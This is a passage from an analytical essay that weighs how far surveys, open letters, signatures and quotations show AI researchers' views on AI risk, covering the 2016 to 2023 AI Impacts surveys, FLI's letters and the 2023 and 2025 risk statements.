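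Grace and colleagues call these differences small. They may be small for judging the field as a whole, but Alexander chose only prestigious researchers, who were less likely to answer the survey. Grace and colleagues found that seniority and citations did not predict when people expected human-level AI. That is some evidence that the missing answers did not bias the survey's dates, but it doesn't show whether they biased its results on danger.

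Even if the majority who did not respond all thought Russell's problem unimportant or unreal, about 15% of the authors contacted, or roughly 245 people, would still have thought it at least moderately important. That assumption is extremely pessimistic, and it still leaves far too many people for anyone to say that no real AI researcher took the argument seriously.

A milder bias is more plausible. If researchers who thought the problem important were twice as likely to reply as those who did not, the 70% among respondents would correspond to about 54% of everyone contacted. The share who considered it at least very important would fall from 39% to about 30%. Even with a bias of this size, the survey would still show wide support for Russell's argument, but not that most researchers thought the problem very important.

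FLI and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the survey, so it was not independent of the people who wanted the risk taken seriously. That funding can't explain why only 8% of respondents thought the problem deserved more work than other problems, because FLI would have hoped for a higher figure.

None of these surveys put the best question to the people the lists were about. The AAAI Fellows, who include many of the field's leaders, were asked about dates. The question about Russell's argument went to conference authors, half of whom had careers of six years or less. Müller and Bostrom did ask eminent researchers about the danger, but only 29 responded.

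### The question asked again in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey twice with nearly the same questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers authors from the same two conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added authors from three more conferences and a journal for the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
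| Replies | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
| Russell's problem is moderately important or less | 61% | 42% | 46% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

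By 2022 a majority of respondents considered Russell's problem at least very important. The share who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems had risen from 8% to 27%, though 40% still thought it less valuable. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before the launch of ChatGPT, so respondents' views on this question had shifted before the event that Bengio connects with his own change of mind.

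The field had grown too fast for these figures to show that most researchers privately agreed in 2015 with the worried researchers on Alexander's list. Half of the respondents to a question in the later survey had worked in their area for five years or less, so many of them had no expert opinion to give when FLI published its letter. The rise may reflect newcomers who had always taken the problem seriously as much as older researchers who changed their minds.

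Sceptics could still accurately cite the 55% of respondents to the 2023 survey who said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research, and worried people could cite the 54% who thought Russell's problem at least very important. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may think both that the public fears the wrong things and that Russell has found a real problem.

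The probabilities are less reliable than the answers about importance. In 2022, one randomly chosen group gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy may come from chance differences between the groups or from a tendency to find more detailed stories more believable. The 5% median is better evidence that researchers did not rule out a catastrophe than that they had worked out its probability.

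The response rate fell with each round, to about 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. They also compared answers by seniority. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in the field. The most senior respondents were somewhat less worried, but the differences are too small to suggest that only beginners were concerned.

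Interest in the subject is a more serious source of bias than seniority. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. If interested people were also more likely to reply, the survey exaggerates concern. Grace and colleagues point out that only about one in ten respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, but they had no way to know how much thought the non-respondents had given it.

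Grace and colleagues also report surveys by other teams, and two of these found less concern. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues got responses from 524 of 2,652 machine learning authors. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked language processing researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That question is closer to the danger claim than the one about Russell's passage, but only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part.

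### Field's survey of 2025

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (10%). Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to.

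In his survey, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Quoting only the first figure would make the dispute of 2015 look settled.

If the same people answered all three questions, at least a fifth must have said both that researchers should be concerned and that the goal was too distant to worry about. Some may have had other AI catastrophes in mind, such as a failure in a power grid. Others may have found it hard to disagree with a statement that researchers should be responsible. The 2015 letter was hard to disagree with for the same reason, and the 78% is probably a better measure of support for a norm of professional care than of fear.

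The safety researchers Field recruited made up about a tenth of the sample, and without them about 75% would still have agreed. The low response rate is a larger worry, because nine in ten people ignored his email and those with no interest in catastrophic risk had little reason to open the survey.

Field also asked his respondents how familiar they were with "instrumental convergence", the idea in Russell's passage and Omohundro's paper that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. He found that 63% had at most heard of the term. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that explaining the concepts better would help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. A researcher can also understand an argument without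 knowing its name, as many of those who read Russell's passage in 2016 presumably did.

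## How much a signature or a quotation should count

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who tout an AI apocalypse and, separately, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". Gizmodo traced the complaints to two open letters from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the January letter on robust and beneficial AI and a July letter on autonomous weapons. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, wrote that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that the campaign against AI could dry up research funding.

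Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the accusation bizarre because thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in those two letters. They also pointed out that investment in AI had grown while the debate intensified, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, the research company Musk had just co-founded. This second argument does not depend on signatures, and it is reasonable evidence against Atkinson's fear about funding, though investment might have grown even faster without the debate.

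ITIF gave the alarmists the award anyway, reporting that they had come first with 27% of a public vote (ITIF 2016). Atkinson granted that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but said both had done the public a disservice by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination".

### Thousands of researchers and two letters

Russell and Tegmark's appeal to the signatures has three premises: that thousands of AI researchers signed, that by signing they endorsed what ITIF was attacking, and that an endorsement from people who build AI counts against ITIF's charge.

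The number is about right for the July weapons letter. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories at its launch. Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a larger count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, so about one signatory in seven was a researcher. The January letter has no such count. If one in seven of its nearly 7,000 signatories also worked in AI or robotics, that would be about 1,000 people. Adding the two groups would count some people twice, because Russell, Horvitz and Mitchell were early signatories of the January letter and are also listed in *Autonomous Weapons*, Portside's reprint of the July one.

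The premise about endorsement is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories fear an arms race that would make such weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. They add that most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" by building them. The danger they describe comes from people using the weapons as intended, with technology they expect to be feasible within years. A signature on this letter therefore supports none of the four claims about research, possibility, danger and urgency, and even Weber, the invented tester who thinks general intelligence is out of reach, could sign it sincerely.

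The January letter supports the research claim, but ITIF was complaining about predictions of an apocalypse, and the letter contains none. People on both sides overlooked this. Gizmodo's writer, defending the signatories, said they had warned of AI escaping human control. Russell and Tegmark responded to ITIF's view that the researchers behind the letters had "unfounded worries" but didn't mention that many of these researchers had expressed no worry about superintelligence.

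The signatures were good evidence against the charge of Luddism. Unlike the Luddites, who smashed looms, these researchers spent their careers building AI and asked for more research on it. But the signatures are evidence that AI is dangerous only if worried people were more likely to sign than unworried people.

### Mild letters and strong ones

An invented example shows how much a letter's wording can affect who signs it. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 300 are worried about advanced AI. Half of the worried researchers and 35% of the rest sign a mild letter in favour of careful research. When another letter names human extinction as a risk, 40% of the worried researchers and 5% of the rest sign it.

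| | Worried researchers who sign | Other researchers who sign | All signatories | Share of signatories who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild letter | 150 of 300 | 245 of 700 | 395 | 38% |
| Letter naming extinction | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 155 | 77% |

A researcher picked at random from this field has a 30% chance of being worried. That chance rises only slightly, to 38%, if she signed the mild letter, but to 77% if she signed the other letter.

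The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a signatory is worried = odds for the whole field × (signing rate of the worried ÷ signing rate of the unworried)

In the example, the odds for the field are 3 to 7. A signature on the mild letter multiplies them by 50/35, or about 1.4, and one on the strong letter by 40/5, or 8. If both groups signed at the same rate, the multiplier would be 1, and a signature would not be evidence of worry, however many people signed.

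The mild letter also has more than twice as many signatures. Anyone who judges the two letters by their totals will therefore mistake the weaker evidence for the stronger. An organiser who wants many signatures has a reason to soften the text, and softer text tends to make each signature less informative about the danger.

A missing name is weak evidence too. In the example, 180 of the 845 people who do not sign the extinction letter (21%) are worried, compared with 30% of the whole field. Those 180 may dislike the wording or petitions in general, or may never have opened the email.

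Nobody has measured how often worried and unworried researchers signed the January 2015 letter. But LeCun, George and Etzioni all signed it while rejecting the urgency claim, so the signing rate was well above zero at least among prominent unworried researchers.

The same rule applies to quotations. Russell wrote that badly aligned machines could end the human species. Very few unworried researchers would write that, so the multiplier for the sentence is large. It is far stronger evidence of Russell's own views than his signature is, but it is not evidence of what his colleagues think.

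### Twelve names from a field of 5,000

Suppose a writer wants to list twelve worried researchers from a field of 5,000. There are 100 to choose from if 2% of the field is worried, and 2,000 if 40% is. A diligent writer will find twelve either way, so a reader can't tell from the list which percentage is right. The list shows only that at least twelve researchers, or 0.24% of the field, are worried.

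A writer can learn a lot about a field's opinion from twelve people by drawing them at random and then asking what they think. If 40% of the field is worried, the chance that at least three of the twelve are worried is about 92%. If 2% is worried, the chance is about one in 650. Alexander's list is flawed as a measure of opinion because he searched for people with a particular view, and it would have the same flaw if he had found fifty of them.

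Sofge's selection for Popular Science was closer to a random sample, but it included only four people. Even if 40% of the field were worried, four researchers chosen at random would all be unworried 13% of the time. Both men's lists would have been more useful if they had reported how many researchers they looked up or approached before they stopped.

### Why people signed the pause letter

People who aren't worried can have many reasons to sign an alarming letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) collects some of these reasons from signatories of an open letter that FLI published in March 2023. The letter called on AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Struckman and Kupiec, who were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signatories whose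 addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. They mostly wanted attention from the public, regulators or the companies themselves. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their rivals were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

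A large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warn about. They talked instead about misinformation, fraudulent emails, lost jobs, people who grow attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the exceptions. He thought even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

Some signatories disagreed with the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. He told the students that "Doomsday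 is not upon us" but would not say whether it was coming.

These people signed much as someone might vote for a party despite disliking half of its manifesto, because of what she hopes will follow. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described doing roughly this: he weighed up the letter and found that on average its sentiment matched his own. So a signatory may not believe every sentence of a letter, even when the sentences are clear. The 2015 letter contained less to disagree with, but its signatories could also have signed for its effects. Selman hoped to calm the press, and Dewey hoped to make safety research respectable.

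The study can't show how common such signatories were. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course and acknowledged an "exceptionally small sample size". People with reservations may also have been more willing to reply than people who agreed with everything and had nothing to explain. If all 106 of those who did not contribute agreed with the letter completely, the doubters would make up at most about a quarter of those approached. The interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them, which guarded against misquotation but also let them soften their views. They were explaining a decision made after the launch of ChatGPT, when job losses and chatbots were widely discussed, so their reasons may differ from those of people who signed in 2015.

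Even the number of signatories is uncertain. The students reported over 50,000 within two months, while the Future of Life Institute later showed 31,810 on its website. The institute may have removed names that failed its checks.

### Signing in company

Baeza-Yates mentioned another reason for signing. He thought the letter could affect the public, given "the main signatories". FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication, so later signatories could see who had already joined.

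A researcher who signs because she trusts Russell's judgement adds a name to the list but no new judgement. Statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If the errors of any two signatories have a correlation of *r*, then *n* signatures carry only as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Take *r* as 0.1, an invented figure but a modest one. A hundred signatures are then worth about nine independent opinions, and 8,000 signatures are worth about ten. Beyond the first few hundred, extra names add almost nothing.

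The decisions to sign were probably somewhat correlated among the 112 early signatories printed with Russell and colleagues' letter. Seven of them worked at DeepMind, seven at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and five at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Colleagues hear the same arguments, and it can be awkward to decline to sign a letter that the head of the organisation has signed.

But people who sign after others aren't always copying them. Someone who shares Davison's unease about raising the subject among respectable scientists might worry for years and sign only when enough eminent people have made it safe. Her late signature still reflects an opinion she formed herself. Organisers of later statements had such people in mind. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) both come with a note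 that the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts are concerned, so that each concerned expert knows about the others.

An outsider who sees only the list can't tell a signatory who was already worried but shy about saying so from one who copied others. Dates help a little, because an early statement made when few others were saying the same thing is better evidence of independent thought than a signature near the end of a long list. Legg, for example, warned about superintelligent machines in his dissertation years before FLI existed, so he can't have been following its letter.

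### Do believers choose the field?

Researchers may also share an opinion because people who hold it are more likely to enter their field. In a comment on Alexander's list on Slate Star Codex, Harald K compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars. He suggested that the astrophysicists stay optimistic despite repeated setbacks because optimists are more likely to take up the subject. He was therefore not surprised that some AI researchers believed in superintelligence.

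Alexander replied that he did not mind people distrusting AI researchers as biased, as long as they did not also distrust everyone else as ignorant. Anyone who made both objections would have "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter, Steve Johnson, pointed out that both objections could still be true, since two groups can be unreliable for different reasons.

Johnson was right about the logic, but Alexander's reply works better as a demand for consistency. Critics had told Hawking and Musk that only AI researchers could judge the matter, so they could not fairly dismiss Russell for being one. If neither AI researchers nor outsiders deserve trust, then LeCun's and Ng's reassurances must be set aside too, leaving only the arguments to judge.

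Harald K's objection also affects the possibility claim and the danger claim differently. Someone who is sure that machines will never think is unlikely to spend a career trying to build one that does, so AI researchers probably overrate the chance of success. But someone who expects such machines to kill everybody also has a good reason to choose another career, so the people who remain are likely to be less afraid than equally well-informed people outside the field. If so, the objection weakens Moravec's confident forecast that machines will surpass people, but it makes Russell's fear somewhat stronger evidence, because he had spent decades in a field that people with that fear tend to avoid.

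Selection has the opposite effect for those who entered the field because they were already worried, such as Yudkowsky. Their concern explains their choice of work, so the choice can't count as extra evidence for the concern.

### The same sixteen people in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is much closer to the danger claim than anything in the 2015 letter, and nobody would sign it because of an interest in driverless cars. But it includes no probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, so a signatory might be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus rather than a machine that escapes control.

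Of the sixteen AI researchers listed first under the 2015 letter, at least ten also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk: Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Hinton, Bengio, Norvig and Banavar. LeCun did not, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The other five, Dietterich, Rossi, George, Phoenix and Etzioni, are not among the hundreds of names visible on the Center's page, which has a button for showing more.

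A 2015 signature does not necessarily show that the signer was worried at the time. Bengio dates his own concern to the months after ChatGPT. Horvitz and Selman both played down the danger in January 2015 and may also have changed their minds since, though perhaps only a little, because Horvitz already thought then that even a small chance of disaster justified precautions. Ten out of sixteen is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If equally eminent researchers who did not sign in 2015 were just as likely to sign in 2023, a 2015 signature does not help predict who signed the later statement.

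The quotations of 2015 did better. They were a fair guide to who would sign the 2023 statement, although the numbers are tiny. Of the ten living people on Alexander's list, Russell, McAllester and Legg had stated the danger most plainly, and all three signed. So did Omohundro, whose quoted words had implied it. Moravec, who welcomed the prospect of being surpassed, and Davison, who declined to give an opinion, are not among the names displayed. Of the seven sceptics whom Sofge, Naam and Popular Science had quoted, only Bengio's name appears there.

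Employers may matter as well. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta, where LeCun worked. Companies may influence what their staff will say in public, but researchers also choose companies whose outlook they share, and the list can't show which happened.

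Even the extinction statement was signed by people who did not expect a catastrophe. They include Vardi and at least five others whom Struckman and Kupiec name as contributors to their study: Rosman, Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen and Alessandro Saffiotti. People can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want governments to guard against it, as they do with nuclear war. The signatures are therefore good evidence that these researchers took the risk seriously, but not that they thought it was large.

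FLI's 2025 statement is more demanding, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. At least three of the sixteen signed, since The Decoder names Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Someone who fears extinction might still refuse, for instance because she thinks a prohibition would be impossible to enforce, so a refusal shows little about fear. The statement's own page gives a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by another group, Ekō. FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), a web page that also displays totals for later letters, gives a higher total of 134,015. Numbers like these measure public support, and AI researchers can only be a small share of the signatories.

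The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Dean Ball and others criticised the 2025 text for giving too little detail about how a moratorium would work. Alexander defended statements of consensus as a way to get people started on the details. If that is their purpose, they can succeed even when the signatories disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Weighing names by expertise

The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the prohibition, so someone would eventually have to decide how to measure it. Climate researchers have faced the same problem, because both sides of the public dispute circulated lists of scientists. In 2010 William Anderegg, James Prall, Jacob Harold and Stephen Schneider tried to determine how much those lists should count in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*.

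"Expert Credibility in Climate Change" covered 1,372 people. It counted 903 as convinced that humans were warming the climate because they had contributed to the main United Nations scientific report on the subject or signed statements supporting it. It counted 472 as unconvinced because they had signed statements against it. Three people were in both groups. Going by the names alone, about a third of the scientists were unconvinced.

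Anderegg and his colleagues then looked up how much each person had published on climate. When they dropped everyone with fewer than twenty climate publications, 817 convinced and 93 unconvinced researchers remained, so about a tenth were unconvinced. Among the researchers who had published the most, 97% to 98% were convinced. Most people on the long list of dissenters had done little work on the subject.

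Lawrence Bodenstein, in a letter to the journal, objected to using publication counts as a measure of expertise. If editors and referees mostly belong to the majority, its members will find it easier to publish, and the count will partly measure which side is dominant. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected to labels such as "sceptic" and "contrarian" for people whose views differed. Another weakness is that nobody had asked the contributors to the United Nations report what they believed. People can work on a report without endorsing all its conclusions, just as Poggio went to San Juan without becoming a believer in superintelligence.

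The method would be harder to use on AI. The climate statements took opposite sides on one question, so a signature showed which side most people were on. Russell and Etzioni both signed the 2015 letter, so a signature on it doesn't show whether the signer was worried, however carefully someone checks the signers' publications. Expertise is also harder to define, because most machine learning papers have nothing to do with what a superintelligent machine would do, whereas a climatologist's papers are about what warms the planet.

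In climate science, counting only the most published researchers nearly eliminated one side. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and her colleagues, the most-cited respondents were nearly as likely as respondents in general to give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so counting only them would leave the division among respondents almost unchanged.
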